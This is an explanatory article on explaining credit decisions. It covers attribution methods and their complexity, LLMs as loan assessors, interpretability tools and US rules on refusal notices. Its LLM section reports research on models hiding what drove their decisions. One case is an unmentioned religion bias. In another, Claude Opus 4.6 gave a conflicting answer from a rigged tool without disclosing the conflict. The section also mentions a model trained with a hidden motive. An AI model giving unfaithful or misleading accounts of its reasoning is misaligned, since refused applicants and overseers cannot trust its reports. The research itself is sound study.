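Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, because a guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard. They proved that for simple one-feature formulas of the form axⁿ − x, with a random *a*, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time under certain reference distributions. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and asked both questions about 20 cases per network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients,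 LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The researchers suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler.

Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. To find out whether a feature matters near a case, a program can try *n* random values within the range and see whether the output moves. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

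1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the width of the range, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five queries give a 92 percent chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90 percent. A lender can easily run thousands of queries on its own model, but an applicant usually can't run any.

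*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a user learns about a model from one explanation, which depends on what the user already knows. Common local explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little or nothing about the model, and become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or that its output changes smoothly. The paper's conjecture is that useful local explanations exist for every case only if the model is already simple. This is unproven, but if true, it would be a problem for post-hoc methods.

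Very simple functions can also be hard to explain. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail with just one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the worked example, a group attribution would give the 4 shared points to history and utilisation as a pair.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no importance ranking of near-duplicate features, which were common in FinRegLab's credit data, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two equally accurate models each rely on a different copy of the same information. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change when the lender switches between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, and one that ties the two copies is incomplete.

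### No surrogate fits everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats eight explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, as versions of one procedure. Each fits a linear model to the opaque model in some neighbourhood of the case being explained. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and in whether they match the opaque model's outputs or its gradients.

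Their theorem depends on the distance between the opaque model *f* and the class G of simple models:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of the error of g at x ]

The quantity *d* is the worst error made by the best possible simple model, so every simple model must be wrong by at least *d* somewhere. Even if an explanation fits perfectly in one neighbourhood, its error reaches *d* in another. Han and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" theorem because no method can be best in every neighbourhood.

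For the additive model, *d* is zero. For the interacting model, the best additive surrogate is

−7 + 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q

This additive formula is wrong by exactly 1 point on every file, and no other additive formula has a smaller maximum error. LIME fits the same formula when it weights all 16 copies equally. The Shapley explanation is exact for half of the files and off by 2 points for the rest.

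In this theorem, complexity means the model's distance, *d*, from the form of the explanation. For linear explanations, a huge network that has learned an almost linear function has a small *d*, which would explain why measured fits don't always decline with depth. Allowing richer surrogates also reduces *d* but makes the explanation longer.

Han and colleagues tested explanation methods on life expectancy data and on applications for home equity loans. When they set features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best at picking out unimportant features. When they added small amounts of noise instead, plain and smoothed gradients did best. Each test favoured the methods that had used a neighbourhood similar to its own.

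To choose between methods, they suggest requiring at minimum that a method be able to recover the weights of an opaque model that is itself linear. With continuous features, gradients met this requirement, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients instead returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Those products are a reasonable measure of each feature's contribution, which depends on the applicant's value as well as on the weight.

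Bordt and von Luxburg deny that Shapley values are local approximations, because these values don't depend on how the model behaves immediately around the applicant. The disagreement is mostly about what "local" means, since Kernel SHAP's neighbourhood extends to the reference profile.

### How hard is the best explanation to find?

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models with on/off features by how much computation it takes to answer questions about one decision. A *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are, like an anchor with 100 percent precision.

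| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | feasible | feasible | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | feasible | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set a sufficient reason? | feasible | feasible | coNP-complete |
| How many files with certain values does the model approve? | #P-complete | feasible | #P-complete |

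"Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists expect that no method this fast exists for any of the other entries. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete counting problems are probably harder still.

For a linear model, a program can answer the first two questions by taking the features in order of weight. The additive model's smallest sufficient reasons for the refusal are its three-problem anchors. In a decision tree, the path to the leaf is always a sufficient reason, but it may include unnecessary tests, and finding the smallest sufficient set is hard. In a network, even checking one proposed set means showing that no combination of values for the other features would change the decision.

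The last row does not follow the expected order. Counting approvals is easy for a tree, where a program can add up the leaves, but it is as hard for a linear model as for a network. The count matters because, when all values are equally likely, an anchor's precision is this kind of count expressed as a share. For linear models, the difficulty comes mostly from weights with many digits. If a scorecard uses modest whole-number points, a program can count the approvals efficiently. A program can also approximate the count efficiently for linear models in general, but probably not for networks.

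These categories don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale and proved that, if its levels really differ, finding the smallest change is harder for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than with 6.

### Shapley values change the order again

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if features are independent, computing exact Shapley values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. For a tree, that average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. Averages add up across trees, so exact values are feasible for random forests and boosted trees.

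For logistic regression, one of the most familiar models in lending, the calculation is #P-hard if the output is a probability. Converting the weighted sum to a probability makes the features interact, so the average depends on how often each sum occurs. If the lender explains the log-odds instead, the calculation is trivial because the model is linear on that scale.

Whether boosted trees or logistic regression is easier to explain therefore depends on the question. Finding the smallest input change that would alter a decision is easy for logistic regression but NP-hard for tree ensembles.

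Correlated features make exact Shapley values harder to compute under conditional replacement. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that the computation can be hard even for a model that outputs one of its inputs unchanged, where the difficulty comes entirely from the data. TreeSHAP's fast, exact answers therefore assume independent replacement, and no fast algorithm is likely to give exact conditional values for every tree.

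Later work has identified more cases where the computation is feasible. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that independent replacement stays feasible for linear regression, trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, even when the inputs depend on one another through a hidden Markov model (a chain of unobserved states). *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) studies models stored as linked tables of numbers. Exact values are feasible if the tables form a simple chain and #P-hard if they can link up in any way, so structure can matter more than size. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable bounds on the exact values instead of the values themselves.

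Even an approximate counterfactual can be hard to compute. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) proves this for Wachter and colleagues' search formula with on/off features. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, whether the model is a network with a single hidden layer, a sum of trees or a nearest-neighbour model.

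This is less serious for a lender than it sounds. With on/off features, a list of changes can't be longer than the number of features, so an error that large means the search found no input with the requested score. A lender that wants any approved file as a starting point can usually take one from its own records.

### A few interactions are enough

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of interactions between features. They began with *neural additive models*, which pass each feature through its own small network and add up the outputs. For these models, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the size of the model. In each check, a verification program tries to prove that the decision can't change within a given range. If the model also includes joint effects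 of groups of features, finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if the size of the groups is limited to a fixed number.

How hard a model is to explain depends on how its groups of interacting features overlap. If history interacts with utilisation, utilisation with income, and income with job length, a program has to analyse all four features together. If the interactions form small separate groups, it can analyse each group alone and then combine the results. The interacting model is the easier kind, because history and utilisation form one group and the other two features stand alone.

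Refaeli and colleagues trained models with separate groups on nine datasets and compared their search with two that remove features one at a time. On the home equity data, their explanations named 21 percent of the features on average and took about 12 minutes each. The other two searches' explanations named 55 and 62 percent and took 50 minutes or more. On the German credit data, their explanations named 31 percent of the features, compared with 66 and 55 percent. The guarantees cover only limited changes to the features left out.

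Restricting the interactions did not make the credit models less accurate. The home equity model was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a model that used every possible pair of features, and the two German credit models tied. On bicycle rental data, using groups of up to four features instead of pairs raised accuracy from 92 to 93 percent but made the explanations much harder to find.

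### Worst cases and working models

A hardness theorem means that no fast method works on every model of a given type. One may still work on the lender's model. For example, Khouna and colleagues' exact search for the smallest change usually took seconds on 100-tree forests, although the problem is NP-hard. For this reason, Artelt and colleagues call for more study of average cases. They also point out that most of the results assume categorical features, so much less is known about continuous features such as incomes and balances.

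Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem has more practical support, because SHAP also did badly on the networks they trained. But those networks were small and used standard datasets, and the test was about changes near the case. The result makes a SHAP contribution an unsafe guide to what a small change would do, but the contribution can still be a correct share of the gap between two scores.

Fast computation doesn't make a model understandable either, since TreeSHAP can compute exact values quickly without showing any of the interactions between features. Most definitions of interpretability depend on human judgement, and Barceló and colleagues don't present computing time as the definitive measure of it. A lender would learn more by measuring how strongly the features interact in its own model, especially among the applicants it refuses.

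## Can the decisions of large language models be explained?

A conventional credit model takes in a fixed list of named features. A large language model (LLM), such as Claude or GPT, takes in and produces text, so it could assess a whole loan application, including the covering letter, from a one-sentence instruction. Anyone can also ask it for its reasons, and it will give a fluent answer that may or may not be faithful to how it reached the decision. Researchers can test those stated reasons, trace the computation inside the model, or translate its internal activity into words.

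### Thousands of inputs and no score

LIME and SHAP switch inputs on and off and record how the model's score changes. An LLM's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an application with bank statements attached can contain thousands. Most tokens mean little on their own. In "I have never missed a payment", deleting "never" turns a good record into a bad one, and deleting "missed" leaves nonsense. Grouping tokens into sentences or facts helps, but someone has to choose the groups.

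SHAP is also hard to apply to an LLM's output, because it needs a number to divide among the inputs. A program can use the probability that the next word is "approve", or ask the model to write down a probability of repayment, but neither number captures the content of a letter several paragraphs long. Many LLMs also write out their reasoning before they decide. If a program deletes a late payment from the application but keeps the reasoning, the reasoning may still mention the late payment. If the model instead reasons again for every altered copy, each query takes much longer, and the answer may change by chance.

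AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, worked out the cost of explaining one loan with a version of SHAP that samples a few of the possible orders:

queries = orders × (features + 1) × reference cases

With 4 orders, 21 features and 5 reference cases, this takes 440 queries, compared with about 2,200 for Kernel SHAP. An application of 2,000 tokens would take about 40,000 queries at the same settings. LIME was practical on the four DeBERTa models because they were small and their inputs were short. Even so, SHAP and LIME are the most common post-hoc methods in research on LLMs and credit, according to the review *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025).

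### Language models as loan assessors

AlMarri and colleagues gave three small LLMs, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the details of loans from LendingClub. Without any training on the task, each model gave a probability that the borrower would repay and a short explanation. For comparison, the researchers trained LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, on the same 21 features. It had an AUC of 0.73, while the LLMs ranged from 0.61 to 0.67.

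The researchers then asked each LLM whether a given feature would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all, and compared the answers with SHAP values for 250 loans. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against the borrower. But for one of them, Gemma 2, the SHAP values indicated that high ratios slightly improved its assessment of the borrower.

This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness because the question was about debt in general, not a particular loan, and SHAP values from four orders are noisy. But any lending textbook would contain the rule the model stated, so the model could have repeated it without following it.

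A lender could instead keep its conventional model and use an LLM only to put the explanation into words. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, tested three commercial LLMs in this role on LendingClub data. The LLMs reliably reproduced a feature ranking that the researchers gave them, but when they had to explain the credit model unaided, their rankings matched SHAP's poorly. An LLM can make a SHAP explanation easier to read, but the explanation is still only as faithful as SHAP.

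### Changing something that should not matter

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt an LLM's account of its own decision. The model produces the account by the same process as any other text, with no special record of how it reached the decision. Asking for an explanation can change the decision. And the model may make things up or write what the reader seems to want.

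Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer without knowing the model's real reasons. They add a cue that should be irrelevant, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The cue must have influenced most of these switches, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, applied this test to models that reason in writing before they answer and found that they did not always mention the cue.

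*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) tests explanations by making realistic edits to questions instead of adding artificial hints. A second LLM changes one concept in a question, such as a person's sex or a medical symptom, and a statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answers. Matton found that some explanations hid the influence of social bias and others misstated which medical evidence had affected the answer.

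Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied the idea to lending. They told seven LLMs from 2025 to act as loan officers and gave them up to 2,500 synthetic applications. One LLM read a sample of the applications and proposed concepts that might sway a decision. For each concept, the program wrote two versions of an application, one promoting the concept and one removing it, and compared the approval rates:

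effect = share approved with the concept − share approved without it

A concept counted as an *unverbalised bias* if its effect was statistically significant and the models cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, fair or not.

| Version approved more often | Models affected | Extra approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
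| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

Two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other, without citing religion in either case. When it refused, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but when it approved, it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The ratio may well have played a part in the refusal, but it can't explain why the decisions differed, because it was identical in both applications.

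The method has some weak points. Rewriting a sentence can change more than the intended concept, and a quality check threw out 42 percent of the candidate concepts for problems like this. The LLM that judged whether a concept had been cited agreed with human judges 84 percent of the time. But when the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the method found 85 percent of them.

The count of unmentioned factors may also be too low, because the test treats a factor as mentioned even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. The test leaves such cases out of the count, although a factor that a model calls irrelevant could still affect its decision.

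For a refused applicant, the main limitation is that these results are averages. An effect of 3.7 points is a net gain of about 93 approvals in 2,500, so religion left most decisions unchanged. A single pair of files with different outcomes is also weak evidence, since LLMs can give different answers to the same prompt. To find out whether religion mattered to one applicant, the lender would have to run both versions of that file many times. This is an ordinary counterfactual test, and it doesn't rely on anything the model writes about itself.

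### Do the stated reasons help anyone predict the model?

Tests with hints become less useful as models improve, because if a model ignores the hint, there is no influence for its explanation to reveal. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They gave 18 models questions built from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other LLMs then saw a second case, drawn from the same real data and differing in one or two features, and predicted the first model's answer to it, both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

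gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations carried some information about its behaviour.

Much of that information could have come from another model, though. Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and for the other four families it fell by less. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from plausible reasons that any capable model could have given. The remainder is small but consistent, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about that model that another model's explanations lack.

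Explanations can also make predictions worse. For the ten models with published figures, between 6 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers on both sides were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

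On the income data, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed than when their sex or race did, so social bias wasn't the usual cause. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used ordinary evidence, such as education and occupation. This is a problem for applicants who are refused, because those decisions will mostly depend on ordinary evidence too.

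Explanations from larger models were no worse than those from smaller ones. In the Qwen 3 family, whose smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters, the gain rose steadily with size, while the commercial models showed no clear trend. Arcuschin and colleagues found little benefit from training a model to reason. On the loan task, a reasoning model and an ordinary model of the same size had the same number of unmentioned biases.

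Stated reasons have one advantage over a list of contributions, because a sentence can express an interaction. If an LLM scored the refused applicant as the interacting model does, it could write that the credit history was too short for such high utilisation, which SHAP's four numbers cannot convey. The applicant would still need evidence that the sentence is true, and the lender could supply it by resubmitting the file with the history corrected, then with the utilisation corrected.

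Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Newer models may therefore leave less written reasoning to examine, which is one reason to study their internal workings.

### Tracing the computation

As an LLM processes a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called *activations*. Everything the model does passes through these numbers, but no single one has an obvious meaning. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing them neuron by neuron produces a diagram too large to use, because a meaningful pattern typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

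An *attribution graph* replaces the neurons with a smaller number of patterns that people can label. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are internal to the network and are not inputs like utilisation. To build a graph, researchers:

1. train a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary;
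2. label each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest;
3. run the LLM on one prompt and choose the word of output to explain;
4. use gradients to estimate how much each active pattern contributed to that word, and to the patterns in later layers;
5. drop the weak links and draw the rest as a network of arrows from the prompt to the output.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a graph to investigate a wrong report by Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

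In the graph, patterns for "ends with 91" were already active while the model processed the question. The model had worked out the answer before it ran the code. Both that answer and the tool's result fed into the final reply, but the link from the model's own answer was stronger. The model's instructions described the tool's output as hidden from the user, and someone who saw only the reply would probably have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

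A loan officer faces the same kind of question. If an LLM refuses a loan and cites the credit report, its stated reason cannot establish whether the report led to the refusal or the model had already decided to refuse, for example when it read the applicant's letter. A graph might show which happened.

However, the graph is a kind of surrogate and shares some of LIME's weaknesses. The dictionary only approximates the activations and can lack a pattern that mattered. Gradients describe small changes, so researchers need to check the estimated effects by experiment. Each graph also covers only one word of output, and Anthropic says that trained researchers have to interpret it carefully. A lender that uses an LLM through another company's online service usually can't see the activations, so only the developer could draw the graph.

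Two leading research groups have scaled back their hopes of explaining whole models by reverse-engineering them. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where researchers had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely.

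Others think the difficulty comes partly from the tools. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the essay's main evidence is an old image classifier. People could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, size alone need not make a network opaque.

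*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also finds neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In its tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain why thousands of them together produced a refusal. Nobody has shown that the effects of an LLM's neurons add up the way a scorecard's points do.

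### Translating activations into words

A *natural language autoencoder* describes one list of activations in a paragraph of text rather than a diagram. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two more copies of the LLM they wanted to explain. The *verbaliser* receives the activations and writes a description. The *reconstructor* tries to recover the activations from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained much of their information.

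For activations *h*, the training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

and the researchers report the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip. Zero means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means that it is perfect.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that had produced the activations. This brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, and the share rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

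This procedure does not reward a description for being true. The two copies could even have developed a private code that only looked like English. To test for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects the model's output. When Claude was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the description suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common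 endings. The edit worked about half the time.

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A description of a loan decision might therefore be right that the model considered missed payments but wrong about how many there were. Someone could catch that error by checking the loan file, but has no comparable way to catch a false claim about the model's reasoning.

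One case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes close to what an applicant might want to know. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions showed that, based on very slight cues, the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

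A lender's LLM could make a similar guess about an applicant from the style of a letter. Arcuschin and colleagues found three models that favoured proficient English without citing it. A translation of the activations might reveal the guess, but that wouldn't prove that the guess affected the decision, because a model can represent a fact without using it. The lender would still have to change the letter and see whether the decision changed.

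Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test of the method, on a model the company had trained to have one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated investigators that could read the translations identified the motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts, but those with other tools did so in less than 3 percent.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each list of activations, and there is one list for every token the model reads or writes. Explaining a long application would mean choosing a few tokens to examine, and that choice could determine what the explanation contains.

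By December 2026, Lindsey judged that translating activations into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic was building monitors on such tools for its working systems. The team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some false alarms from a monitor are acceptable because a person can investigate each one. But an applicant who is refused a loan gets a single explanation and usually cannot investigate it, so for now a translation is better suited to giving the lender ideas to test than to explaining the refusal to the applicant.

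## What reasons must a lender give a refused applicant?

An American lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, whether it relied on a scorecard, a thousand boosted trees, a language model or a loan officer's judgment. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history arguing that people should learn, for example, that a recent change of job counted against them, and not only that they did not meet the lender's standards.

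### What an American notice must contain

Regulation B sets out the detailed rules that implement ECOA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes official comments on how to apply it. The lender must send its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an *adverse action notice* that states the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them.

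The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Regulation B does not accept a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so telling the refused applicant only that they scored 3.5 against a limit of 0 would break the rule. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds several points:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
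- A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must give it.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- If a model and a person both play a part, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the model's result falls in a grey area and a person then refuses, they must come from both.

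The refused applicant could therefore receive a notice that lists length of credit history, credit utilisation, delinquency and number of inquiries. The notice would be accurate under both the additive and the interacting model, but it would not show that history and utilisation interact in the second. Once a model has dozens or hundreds of features, it is less obvious which four factors the lender should name.

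Lenders usually link each feature, or group of features, to a *reason code*, which stands for a standard phrase they can print on the notice. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons. If the true reason isn't on the form, the lender can't just tick the closest one, according to an official comment quoted in CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022).

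The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if inquiries are one of them. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain only the score, which may be just one input to the lender's decision.

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes for the notices. Lenders who have to explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants should be able to see why they were refused and then improve their position or correct a mistake in the record. An inaccurate notice defeats both purposes.

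### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are, and may not use an algorithm that prevents them from doing so. A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, from 2023, covered the proper use of the sample forms.

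The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In the Federal Register (2025), the agency gave general reasons: guidance should reduce the burden of compliance, the agency was cutting back enforcement, and guidance is generally not binding. It did not argue that complex models deserve different treatment, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

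The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation of the rules but did not repeal ECOA, Regulation B or the official comments. The circular had drawn its main conclusions from these sources.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Shanklin and colleagues report that the final rule left the notice requirements in place. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, an overview of the regulation, mentions no change to refusal notices and still lists them among the subjects the regulation covers. The best-known change removed the *effects test*, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory results, even if the lender did not intend them. The overview also describes changes to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for particular groups. The amendments took effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*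 (2026), a report to Congress.

Four organisations have challenged the amendments in court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until January 2027 and that the amended rules apply in the meantime. The challenge concerns discrimination, discouragement and the special programmes, so the outcome should not affect the duty to give reasons.

Enforcement is less certain. The CFPB said in 2025 that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that states and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

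### The missing reasons at Earnest

Massachusetts used such powers in a 2025 settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used models to approve and price loans. The state attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest sent applicants reasons that were wrong or too vague.

Employees at Earnest who turned down an application manually had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu lacked factors that the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree, and the average default rate among the school's former students. When the true reason was missing, employees chose another one. Earnest later used a program to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to give a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the application, without being able to see how it had reached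 the decision.

Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million, which also settled discrimination claims. It must report regularly on its compliance, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office). It also agreed to keep the inputs and the model's prediction for every application. Records like these would let someone rerun the model later and check whether the reasons in a notice were right.

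Opacity caused only part of this problem. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people. Even with a fully readable model, a lender will send false notices if its list of reasons lacks the right one.

### Two official ways to choose the reasons

The CFPB's comments don't require any one method of selecting reasons, but they give two examples. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, taken either among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark or among all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results to either example is also acceptable.

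Here is how the additive model's points would compare for the refused applicant, if all 16 possible files were equally common:

| Comparison group | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Passed by up to 2 points | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Passed by up to 1 point | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.67 |

The delinquency is the main reason in the first two rows but not a reason in the third, because everyone who passed by up to 1 point also had a delinquency. The comments don't define how close to the passing mark "slightly above" is, so a lender could defend either list.

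Both examples also depend on each factor having its own score, as it does in a scorecard. In the interacting model, a short history has no fixed number of points, so the lender can't compare its score with an average. The lender has to find another method, and it is unclear what would count as "substantially similar" results.

### From a model to a notice

Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for models like this. The bank later filed a patent application for it. To produce a notice, a lender would:

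1. combine closely related features into groups that an applicant would recognise, such as "inquiries";
2. choose the profile of an applicant it would approve;
3. divide the difference in log-odds between the two applicants by Shapley values, switching whole groups at a time;
4. name the groups with the largest contributions.

The demonstration used simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features. The model was a neural network with restrictions on six of the features so that, for example, more delinquencies could never lower the predicted risk. Without such restrictions, a lender might have to tell an applicant that they were refused for having too few late payments. The restrictions did not reduce accuracy on new data, where the network had an AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.787 for an unrestricted one.

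The example lender refuses anyone with more than a 25 percent chance of default. The approved profile takes the 75th percentile of each feature and has a 1.6 percent chance. The procedure divided the gap for two refused applicants as follows:

| Group | Applicant with a 29% risk | Applicant with an 86% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Delinquency | 0 | 4.48 |
| Inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
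| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The first applicant's notice would list the length of the credit history and the inquiries, and the second's would list delinquency and the length of the credit history.

Grouping correlated features matters for the second applicant. When Nair and colleagues treated all ten features separately, three of the four largest contributions came from different measures of late payment. A notice with four reasons would have listed nearly the same reason three times. Separating correlated features can also produce credit files that could not exist.

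Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a lender can't get the group values by adding up ordinary Shapley values. For the second applicant, the three late-payment features totaled 4.55 when treated separately and 4.48 when treated as a group. The value for credit history rose from 1.57 to 1.79, although it was a single feature both times. When features interact, regrouping some of them can change the values of the rest.

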